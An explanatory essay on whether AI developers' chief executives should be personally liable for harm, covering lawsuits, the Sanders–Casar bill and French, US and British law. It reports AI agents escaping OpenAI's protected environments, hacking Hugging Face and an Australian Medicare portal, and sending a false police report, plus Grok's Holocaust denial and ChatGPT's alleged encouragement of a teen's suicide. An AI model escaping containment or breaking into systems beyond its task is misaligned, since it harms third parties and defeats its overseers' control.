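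The harder problem for Huang is harm that happens before there is a product, because rules that begin when a product goes on sale would not cover it. In July 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, hundreds of AI agents escaped their supposedly protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI allegedly took days to notice.

Huang rejected calls for AI labs to slow down together but said that labs unable to control their systems should close, according to *Jensen Huang, PDG de Nvidia, estime que les laboratoires d'IA devraient fermer*. US Senator Bernie Sanders replied that his own bill would do that. Such a lab may not close voluntarily, so someone would need the power to close it, which would probably require the kind of law Huang is wary of.

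### Public Citizen and others want a court to stop the companies

On 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris Call, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen, which announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), brought it with Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two belonging to SpaceX.

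The complaint names no executives as defendants, although it quotes them at length. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go really badly. The plaintiffs use these statements to show that the companies knew about the danger. Someone suing Altman personally would want the same quotations, since a case against an individual usually depends on showing that the person knew about a risk and went ahead anyway.

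The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the complaint names five such practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response. The plaintiffs will find it hard to win because they must persuade a judge that building these systems is already unlawful, although Congress has not regulated the technology. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) notes that this lack of regulation may change now that Democrats have won control of Congress.

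Some of the complaint's examples are of the kind Macron was asked about. The plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Macron would let companies build agents and hold the companies responsible when the agents cause harm. The plaintiffs, however, think the possible harm is too large to compensate for afterwards, so they are asking for an order to stop instead of money. If they won, the people in those examples would receive no compensation from this suit.

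Such an order could still reach the executives. In American courts, an injunction against a company generally binds its officers once they know about it, and a judge can jail those who defy it. Altman isn't a defendant, but if the plaintiffs won and he told OpenAI to keep training new models anyway, he could face a judge himself.

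## The case for holding chief executives personally liable

People who want chief executives to be personally liable for harm done by AI usually want the company to be liable too. They argue that a company pays fines with its shareholders' money, so a fine may cost the person who made the dangerous decision very little.

Suppose a chief executive owns 0.5 percent of an AI developer and will get a €10 million bonus if its new agent goes on sale by June. She skips a required safety test to meet the date, and the European Commission fines the company €600 million. Her share of that loss is about €3 million, so she gains about €7 million by skipping the test, even if she was certain to be caught.

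Trae Stephens's idea that company liability already works like personal liability fits Sam Altman particularly badly, because Altman told US senators in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. If he still holds none, a fine on OpenAI would not directly cost him money.

Those who prefer company liability reply that shareholders who have just lost €600 million will want the board to cut her pay, reclaim the bonus or dismiss her. Whether the board does so depends on who controls it. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. After Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay US regulators $5 billion over privacy violations, some shareholders sued, alleging that the directors had overpaid so that the regulators would leave Zuckerberg out of the case. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so the court never ruled on the allegation.

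Punishing a company can also hurt people who had no part in the offence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a US jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron, and most of its 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to help them. Regulators can avoid this by keeping fines too small to ruin a company, but smaller fines also deter less. Imprisoning one executive instead would let the company's engineers keep their jobs.

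### What insurance can't cover

Suing a chief executive for money may achieve less than it seems to, because an executive who loses could still keep their house, savings and job. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, lets a company reimburse an executive for damages in many cases where the executive acted in good faith, and companies buy insurance to cover much of the rest.

A company can't serve a chief executive's prison sentence for her, though, or buy back her right to run companies if a court bans her. British financial regulators have tried to make fines equally personal. The Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their managers, or to insure against them.

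Opponents usually reply that prosecutors rarely convict senior executives, because they must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt against people with very good lawyers. A chief executive may worry more about a fine the company will certainly pay than about a prison sentence that almost nobody serves. Prison also doesn't pay the victim's medical bills, so it can only supplement company liability.

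### Raine v. OpenAI

Thousands of people may contribute to an AI model, but only a few can decide to release it or overrule a warning about it. Matthew and Maria Raine say that Altman did both. Their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August they sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

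The parents claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, and that the defendants were negligent. Their case against Altman personally is about the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to May 2024 to get ahead of a Google announcement, which cut months of planned testing to a week, and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

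In California, a company officer is liable for wrongs that he personally directs or takes part in, even if he was acting for the company, but running the company doesn't by itself make him liable for its other wrongs. In 1986 the state's supreme court let a woman sue the directors of her condominium association on this basis. She had put up outside lights after a burglary, the directors had made her disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night.

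The link between decision and harm is much less direct in the Raines' case. A jury might accept that Altman rushed the launch and still doubt that a few more weeks of testing would have changed what ChatGPT wrote to Adam.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility the following month, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court is reported to have held Altman personally liable, so the parents' account of his role is still an allegation.

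Other plaintiffs have copied the approach. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two American legal groups, filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in November 2025. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, its investor Microsoft, and Altman. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers another suit, which a Canadian mother brought in California over her daughter's death.

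A verdict against Altman would establish that he had done something wrong himself, which a verdict against OpenAI might leave open. That may matter a good deal to the parents, even though OpenAI or its insurers would probably pay any damages. Defenders of company liability can fairly doubt the need to name him, since the parents could demand the same emails and question him under oath if they sued only the company. Naming a famous chief executive also attracts publicity and increases the pressure to settle.

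Settlements can prevent even that. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and its two founders over her son's suicide, and the parties settled in January 2026 without a trial.

### Prison in the Sanders–Casar bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want penalties that go much further than damages. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. A summary they published before introducing the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to circumvent the bill's bans. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

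According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

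The prison term applies to "persons", and the summary doesn't distinguish a chief executive from an engineer. The ban in the introduced text is broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system, which would seem to include investors. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason. A chief executive who had read a warning that a model might fall under the ban, and told her staff to keep training it, could be criminally liable even if she hoped the warning was wrong.

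This is a different kind of rule from the one Macron was asked about, because it punishes people for building a dangerous system even if it never harms anyone. Common Dreams reports that Casar compares the 20-year term to the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorization. The comparison makes sense for a technology that might do irreversible damage the first time it fails. Someone who leaked a few thousand customers' bank details through a badly configured refund agent would face little risk of punishment under the bill, unless the model behind the agent was illegal.

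That exception may be rather large. The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and one of the six listed is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the whole bill, points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research. By the sponsors' own description, then, the leading labs already have systems that the bill would outlaw. People facing 20 years in prison need to know what is illegal, and a list of traits that "could lead to" superintelligence doesn't define that very precisely. This is a good objection to the drafting, which Congress could tighten without dropping personal liability.

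The bill has not become law. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress.

### Who else wants this

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar ban. His bill would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. At least some of those offences would have to apply to people, since a company can't go to prison. The idea of personal liability is already familiar in France, where prosecutors have pursued technology executives, including Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov.

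Many advocates of tough AI laws still aim them at companies. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed letting prosecutors seek criminal penalties when a company's AI takes part in a crime. But the penalties listed in The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) are fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring. A model state law published in July by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Tsalidis, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, 2026).

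Legal scholars have also written much more about the liability of AI companies than about that of their executives. The academic case for holding individuals liable mostly comes from older work on corporate crime. In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), for example, the American law professor John Coffee argued that a fine large enough to deter a big company would also hurt its workers and customers.

Laws that already make executives liable in other industries are a better guide to how this could work than the AI proposals, because courts and regulators have applied most of them to real people.

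### John Park and the rats

John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about filthy conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. Its inspectors found rodents at another warehouse, in Baltimore, in late 1971, and still found signs of them when they returned in March 1972. Prosecutors charged both the company and Park. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had asked the responsible staff to deal with the problem and couldn't have done anything more constructive.

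A jury convicted him, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. His fine was $250.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the prosecution must show that the company broke the law, that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The prosecution doesn't have to show that he intended the violation or even knew about it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

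This is close to strict personal liability, although lawyers disagree about how close. The Court said the law requires the highest standard of foresight and vigilance, but not the impossible. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences, but one judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent.

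Prosecutors can use the doctrine only if a statute makes the company's conduct a crime, and courts apply it mainly to laws that protect public health and safety, such as those on food and medicines. The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI agents, so Congress would have to create an offence before anyone could be held liable under the doctrine.

### Signing for the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must now sign its quarterly and annual reports, certifying that they fairly present the company's finances. An executive who signs a report knowing that it fails the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If she does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

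These penalties apply only to executives who certify figures they know are false, so fraud or losses at the company aren't enough. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in the accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

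Another part of the same Act is much stricter. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive must repay certain bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares. Courts have held that this applies even if the misconduct wasn't hers. However, she only has to return money that she earned on the basis of false accounts.

AI companies already make statements that a chief executive could certify. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its models outgrow its ability to operate them safely. It also quotes similar promises by Meta and Anthropic, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to act on them. A law could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the company had run the promised tests and that no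 model had crossed the threshold for halting development.

California came close to holding executives personally liable in 2024. An early version of its AI safety bill, SB 1047, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's author removed the perjury provision after industry opposition, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway. SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, forbids false statements about catastrophic risks, but its fines fall on the company.

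### Named managers in Britain

British banking rules are meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. A regulator can fine her or ban her from the industry if it shows that the bank broke a rule in one of those areas and that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that idea before it applied to anyone.

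Carlos Abarca's case is probably the nearest thing to a precedent for AI agents. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB in April 2018, when it moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them couldn't access their money. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined Abarca £81,620, because he had accepted a supplier's assurances of its readiness without checking them properly. A manager at a company that buys an AI agent could easily make the same mistake.

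The regulator in Abarca's case fined the head of IT, not the chief executive, which also supports a complaint about holding named managers liable. A company that knows a regulator will look for an individual to hold responsible could give the risky job to someone junior enough to be expendable. Banking regulators limit this by approving senior managers and requiring banks to assign them certain responsibilities, but they can't stop a chief executive from pressuring the person who holds the title.

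Senior managers can also be prosecuted if their decisions cause a bank to fail. The manager must have known that the decision might bring the bank down, and her conduct must have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect of her. The maximum sentence is seven years.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media, search engines and some AI chatbots, a senior manager can be prosecuted in two main situations, but not just because a child sees something harmful on her company's website. In the first situation, the regulator, Ofcom, demands information and requires the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence, for example by ignoring the demand or knowingly giving false information, the named manager is also guilty if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

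In the second situation, Ofcom has found that the company broke certain duties to protect children and has ordered it to put things right. The company commits a crime if it disobeys that order without a reasonable excuse. An officer commits the same crime if she consented to the disobedience, knowingly let it happen, or allowed it through her own neglect. The maximum sentence in both situations is two years.

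### The same failure under each rule

The escape at OpenAI that became known in July 2026 involved more than 1,000 AI agents, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Suppose something similar happened at another developer, and a law made it an offence for the company to lose control of its agents.

Under a rule like the one in Park, the chief executive would probably be guilty, because she had authority over the monitoring and it failed, unless she could show she had been powerless to prevent the failure. Under the British banking model, a regulator would look up who was responsible for monitoring and ask what that person had done about it. She would have a strong defence if she had paid for a good alarm system and tested it, and an engineer had secretly switched it off, but not if nobody had been watching the agents at weekends because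 she had refused to pay for it. Under a certification rule, the quality of the monitoring would matter only if she had signed a statement that it worked while knowing it didn't.

These differences also affect whether a named person will ask questions, and getting her to ask is perhaps the most attractive argument for naming one. A manager who is liable for her own neglect has good reason to ask whether the alarm works, because not knowing is no excuse and a record of having asked will help her. If the law punishes only knowingly false statements, she may prefer not to find out. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this by also making executives certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them. A Park-style rule gives her every reason to ask, but it may also deter careful people from taking the job, since they could be convicted despite doing nearly everything right.

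Critics reply that personal liability mainly produces paperwork. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives had their subordinates sign certificates too, and relied on those when signing their own. Some of those signatures probably made somebody check a figure, while others only spread the blame. Whether the British rules have made banks more careful has to be judged from evidence, not from their design.

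Most of these rules would punish executives only for their own neglect or false statements. The Raines' claim and the Sanders–Casar bill also depend on what a person did, though the bill covers only violations that are at least reckless. The main exceptions are the Park doctrine, at least on its harsher reading, and the repayment of bonuses. Under the other rules, an executive who had behaved well would have little to fear beyond the expense and distress of proving it.

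They are also compatible with putting the company first. Acme pleaded guilty in the same case as Park, and TSB's fine was nearly 600 times the size of Abarca's. If Macron meant only that the company should pay before anyone pursues its chief executive, he could accept almost everything that supporters of personal liability propose. If he meant that chief executives should be exempt, he would have to explain why a bank's head of IT should be personally liable for failing to check a supplier, but the head of an AI company shouldn't be for overruling her safety team.

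## When French law can reach a company and its chief executive

Until 1994, French courts could hardly ever convict a company of a crime. If a factory's negligence killed someone, prosecutors had to charge a person, often the boss. French criminal law was therefore roughly the opposite of Macron's position. It has since moved some way towards his view, and civil law was already fairly close to it.

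### Whose offence the company answers for

The first paragraph of article 121-2 of the Penal Code, which the Constitutional Council quotes in *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* (2020), makes a company criminally liable for offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf. A prosecutor has to prove that there was an offence, that an organ or representative of the company committed it, and that they did so on the company's behalf.

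A conviction requires an offence committed by a person. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so a prosecutor who wants to convict a developer over its agent's actions has to find a human act or omission behind them.

For a company to be liable, the person who committed the offence must be one of its organs or representatives. An official answer published by the Assemblée nationale lists the shareholders' meeting, the board and the chief executive as examples. An employee with no power to represent the company doesn't count, even if the company profited from the offence. Someone who runs the company without holding the title can count, because a company could otherwise escape liability by appointing a front man.

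The person must also have acted on the company's behalf. A chief executive who releases a dangerous agent early to beat a rival meets this condition, but one who uses the agent to steal from the company does not.

Under the article's third paragraph, the company's liability does not exclude that of the individuals who committed the same acts or helped with them. A court can convict both, and the article does not require a prosecutor to begin with the company. The French state is exempt, so if a ministry misuses an AI agent, a court can convict an official but not the ministry.

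The Constitutional Council's commentary describes the company's guilt as a "reflection" of an individual's. In one case, an appeal court found that the French state railway, SNCF, or its staff who controlled the decisions, had been negligent over an accident at a station. In January 2000, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, overturned that ruling because the appeal judges had not established that an organ or representative of the company committed the offence.

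The court later relaxed this requirement for some years and let judges presume that an organ or representative was responsible. It now requires them to identify one again, according to Soulier Avocats' *La nécessaire identification de l'organe ou du représentant*. Judges can convict the company without convicting that person, even if the prosecutor never charged them.

This makes company liability much less appealing in cases where many people contributed. If an engineer shortened a test and a middle manager accepted the wrong permissions, neither may be senior enough to make the company liable. The court has been more flexible with large corporate groups. In a 2021 bribery case, it accepted that employees of other companies in the Alcatel group had in practice represented the parent company, although none had formal authority to do so. American AI companies with French subsidiaries could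 face the same argument.

### Carelessness at a distance

Most crimes in France require intent. Carelessness is a crime only where a statute makes it one, as with causing death or injury. There is no offence of careless theft, so if a bug led an AI agent to empty customers' bank accounts, perhaps nobody would be guilty of a crime, although the customers could still claim compensation.

Where carelessness is a crime, the degree of fault needed to convict someone depends on how directly they caused the harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to prepare prescriptions, and the agent prescribes an adult dose for a child. A nurse who gave the dose without checking it caused the harm directly, so ordinary carelessness could be enough to convict her. The developer's chief executive only helped create the situation, so a conviction would require a more serious fault.

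Under *Code pénal article 121-3* (2017), ordinary carelessness is not enough to make a chief executive in this position criminally liable. She is liable only if she deliberately broke a specific safety duty set by law or regulation, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk she could not have been unaware of. It is unsettled whether the testing duties in the EU's AI Act are specific enough to meet the first condition.

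French lawyers call the second kind a *faute caractérisée*. The criminal court in Bonneville defined it in a case about the 1999 Mont Blanc tunnel fire, which killed 39 people. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the court decided in 2005 that a fault reaches this level when it is part of an accumulation of careless acts, or of a pattern of indifference or lack of rigour. Failing to act can be enough. The court convicted the tunnel's head of safety and the former chairman of the French company that ran the tunnel. The former chairman received a suspended prison sentence.

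Under this test, a chief executive who had received several reports of wrong doses and left the agent running would be at serious risk of being held liable, but one who had approved a reasonable-looking test plan that missed the problem probably wouldn't be.

Parliament introduced this protection in July 2000, largely because mayors were facing prosecution over accidents they had only remotely caused. It protects individuals but not companies. A chief executive's carelessness can be too slight to convict her but still enough to convict the company she represents. Because of this difference, the justice ministry told prosecutors in a February 2006 circular to charge both the company and the individual, as a rule, for intentional offences. For unintentional ones, they should preferably charge only the company, and add an individual if there was enough evidence of a personal fault.

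This almost exactly matches the priority reading of Macron's remark, in which executives are responsible only for what they did themselves. He could have cited it as existing French policy, at least for accidents.

But the company's fine would be small. The maximum criminal fine for a company is five times the maximum for an individual. The Cour de cassation (2017) set out this rule in a case about exposing someone to an immediate risk of death or serious injury. An individual faces up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine for that offence, so a company faces a fine of up to €75,000. For causing a death through carelessness, the usual maximum for a company is €225,000. An AI developer could easily pay that, and the AI Act's fines are a much bigger threat. For some offences, courts can add other penalties that might do the company much more harm, including a ban on the activity that led to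 the offence.

### Passing responsibility down

A chief executive can also avoid criminal liability by delegating her powers. In decisions on 11 March 1993, the Cour de cassation held that the head of a business can do this if no statute forbids it and she took no personal part in the offence. She must prove that her delegate had the competence, authority and means to do the job.

For example, the chief executive of an AI developer might give her safety director the power to block any release, along with a budget and a team of testers. If the safety director then approved an agent without reading the test results, she would face prosecution instead of the chief executive. But if the safety director had tried to block the agent and been overruled by the chief executive, the delegation would not protect the chief executive, because the safety director would have lacked real authority and the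 chief executive would have taken part in the decision herself.

The company stays liable whether or not powers have been delegated, because the courts treat someone with delegated powers as its representative. Boeringer and Millerand, two French lawyers, note that some scholars think the courts have, in certain decisions, treated people as representatives even without any delegation.

Delegation is sensible in a company with thousands of employees, since one person can't check everything. But as with Britain's named managers, the risk may end up with someone who can't say no in practice. French courts guard against this by looking at what the person could actually do, whatever her contract says, but only after the accident.

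### When a victim can sue the chief executive

Macron's order of liability, with the company first, is much clearer in civil law. In fairly broad terms, the Commercial Code makes directors liable to outsiders for faults in their management. But courts have required a separable fault (*faute séparable*), one that they can separate from the director's job and treat as her own. If they applied the Code literally, a customer could sue a chief executive over almost any bad decision.

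On 20 May 2003, the Cour de cassation gave the modern definition of the fault that makes a director personally liable to third parties. The director must have intentionally committed a particularly serious fault that is incompatible with the normal exercise of the office. The court held a company manager personally liable who had assigned the same debts twice and so deceived a supplier about whether her company could pay.

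An AI executive could meet this test in a similar way. Suppose a French bank asks a developer whether its payment agent has ever sent money to the wrong account. The chief executive has just read a report of 40 such errors, but because she wants the contract, she replies in writing that there have been none. The agent then misdirects the bank's money. She lied deliberately about something serious, and deceiving customers is not part of a chief executive's normal job.

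She would almost certainly not meet it if she had only cut some testing because earlier versions had passed. That may have been careless, and the bank could have a good claim against the company. But setting release dates is part of a chief executive's job, and she didn't intend to do anything wrong.

An allegation like the Raines', that Sam Altman overruled safety staff to launch a model early, is a difficult case. Such a decision would be deliberate, but choosing a launch date isn't in itself a serious wrong. A French claimant would probably need to show that the chief executive knew of a grave danger and accepted it. California's rule is easier on the claimant because it doesn't require such a serious fault.

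Directors' protection against civil claims has limits. An intentional crime by a director normally counts as a separable fault, and criminal courts have ordered convicted managers to compensate victims without checking for a separable fault. If the company goes bankrupt, its liquidator can ask a court to make directors cover part of the unpaid debts when their mismanagement contributed to the shortfall, although simple negligence isn't enough. In that case, directors pay only after the company has run out of money.

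French Business Law's *Article 4-1 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure* reproduces the rule that a victim can still seek compensation in a civil claim when there was no unintentional criminal fault. This rule helps victims most against the company, because a claim against its director still has to pass the separable-fault test.

### Pavel Durov

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport in August 2024. Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation. Judges can take this step, which comes before any trial, only if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence.

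French prosecutors suspected Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, of complicity in running a platform that allowed organised groups to carry out illegal transactions, and in the distribution of child abuse images, drug trafficking and fraud. They also suspected him of refusing to give investigators information they were entitled to. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Telegram was ignoring official requests from French investigators at the time.

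Durov is personally accused of allowing other people to trade drugs and share the images on a service he controlled, not of doing so himself. Telegram replied that it obeyed EU law, that Durov had nothing to hide, and that it was absurd to blame a platform or its owner for other people's abuse of it. Durov has denied wrongdoing and objected to charging a chief executive with crimes committed by users. About a month after the arrest, Telegram said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

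The judges first barred Durov from leaving France and set bail at €5 million, then gradually lifted the restrictions in 2025. They questioned him a fourth time in July 2026, for more than six hours. His lawyers said afterwards that the investigators still had no evidence for the accusations, according to the Russian state newspaper Российская газета's *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026). The lawyers have also filed complaints with French and European courts, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*.

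The investigation was still open at the end of that month, when one of Durov's lawyers told the Russian state news agency he had nothing to say about it (РИА Новости's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026)). The case shows that a technology chief can end up before a French judge, but after nearly two years there had been no trial, so it shows little about whether a court would convict one.

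### X, Grok and Elon Musk

The investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, is closer to the question Macron was asked, because part of it concerns an AI system's output. It began with two reports to prosecutors in January 2025, one of them from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament in Macron's party. Both said that someone might be using X's recommendation algorithm for foreign interference. When the Paris prosecutor's office handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie that July, it said the targets already included both the company and individuals (Parquet de Paris (2025)).

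Prosecutors widened the case in November 2025 to cover French-language posts in which Grok, the chatbot built into X, questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. They also added suspicions about child abuse images, after X's reports of such material in France fell by 81.4 percent between June and October following a change to its detection tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk's X Offices in France*. Around the new year, users had Grok generate huge numbers of sexualised images of real women and children.

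On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, who had been X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Parquet de Paris (2026) describes them as managers of the platform "de fait et de droit", meaning in practice and in law. "De fait" presumably refers to Musk, since Yaccarino held the title. Someone who runs a company in practice can be its representative under article 121-2, so if prosecutors prove that Musk was in charge and committed an offence, they may be able to hold the companies liable too.

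Musk and Yaccarino did not attend their interviews. They did not have to, according to Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026), and prosecutors said their absence would not delay the case. On 6 May, the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place five suspects under formal investigation: Musk, Yaccarino, and the companies X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp.

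The list of suspected offences in the May announcement by Parquet de Paris (2026) has nine entries. They include:

- complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images
- spreading sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented
- fraudulently extracting data and tampering with a data-processing system
- collecting personal data unlawfully and failing to secure it
- running a platform to enable illegal transactions, which is also an accusation against Durov
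- denying crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok

Holocaust denial will be hard to prove against a person. Grok wrote the posts, but a chatbot can't intend to deny the Holocaust, and it is unlikely that anyone at X wrote or requested them. Prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive knew what Grok was producing and chose to let it continue. If they can't, the Holocaust denial case against the companies is also likely to fail, because there would be no offence by a person for which to hold them liable.

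X denies wrongdoing. It called the allegations "baseless" and the search "staged", while Musk called it a "political attack" (Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). X has some reason to be suspicious of a case that began with a complaint from the president's party. But Hendrix points out that much of the evidence is public, and anyone could see Grok's images in January.

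If Musk ignores a summons from the judges too, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains. Getting him to France may be harder, as US justice officials have reportedly refused to help with the investigation, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory. In late August, Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section and led the Durov investigation, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The judges had apparently not ordered it yet.

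### Why Macron's preference doesn't bind prosecutors

Macron had no say in whether these cases named individuals. Two days after Durov's arrest, he wrote that the arrest was "in no way a political decision" and that the judges would rule on the matter.

French prosecutors work under the authority of the justice minister, and the president formally appoints them, but since 2013 the law has forbidden the minister to give them instructions in individual cases. Investigating judges are fully independent. Once they have a case, they can place people under formal investigation even if the prosecutor never mentioned them. If the prosecutor declines to act, victims can often bring a case directly to an investigating judge.

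The justice minister could issue a general circular to prosecutors, like the one of 2006, asking them to concentrate on the company when an AI agent causes harm by accident. That would be the simplest way for Macron to put his remark into practice, and it wouldn't need a vote in parliament. Prosecutors could still charge an executive they thought had committed a serious personal fault. Parliament would have to change the Penal Code to prevent that.

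Beaussonie (2015) explains in *La personnalité juridique en droit pénal* that civil liability is about assets, so it can be met with anyone's money. Criminal liability belongs to the person who committed the act, and nobody else can take it over. Macron's remark describes French civil law well, since the victim normally gets her money from the company and can sue its chief executive only for something close to deliberate wrongdoing. In criminal law, the remark is roughly right for accidents. For intentional offences, which make up most of the accusations against Durov and Musk, French law does not put the company's liability before the chief executive's, and the official policy since 2006 has been to prosecute chief executives alongside their companies.

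## Who would pay if an AI agent caused harm in France

Macron was asked about an AI agent that did damage by itself. The French cases against Telegram and X are instead about what users did and what a chatbot wrote. Australia has had a case in which an agent did damage by itself, and although the harm was small, the case is a good starting point for working out who would pay in France.

### The Medicare breach

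In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the incident through emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

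OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach only when it went back through old test runs, after its agents had hacked the American company Hugging Face. Its security team had written up the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the news took another week to reach the prime minister's office.

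OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Sam Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised again, promised immediate notification in future and said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches.

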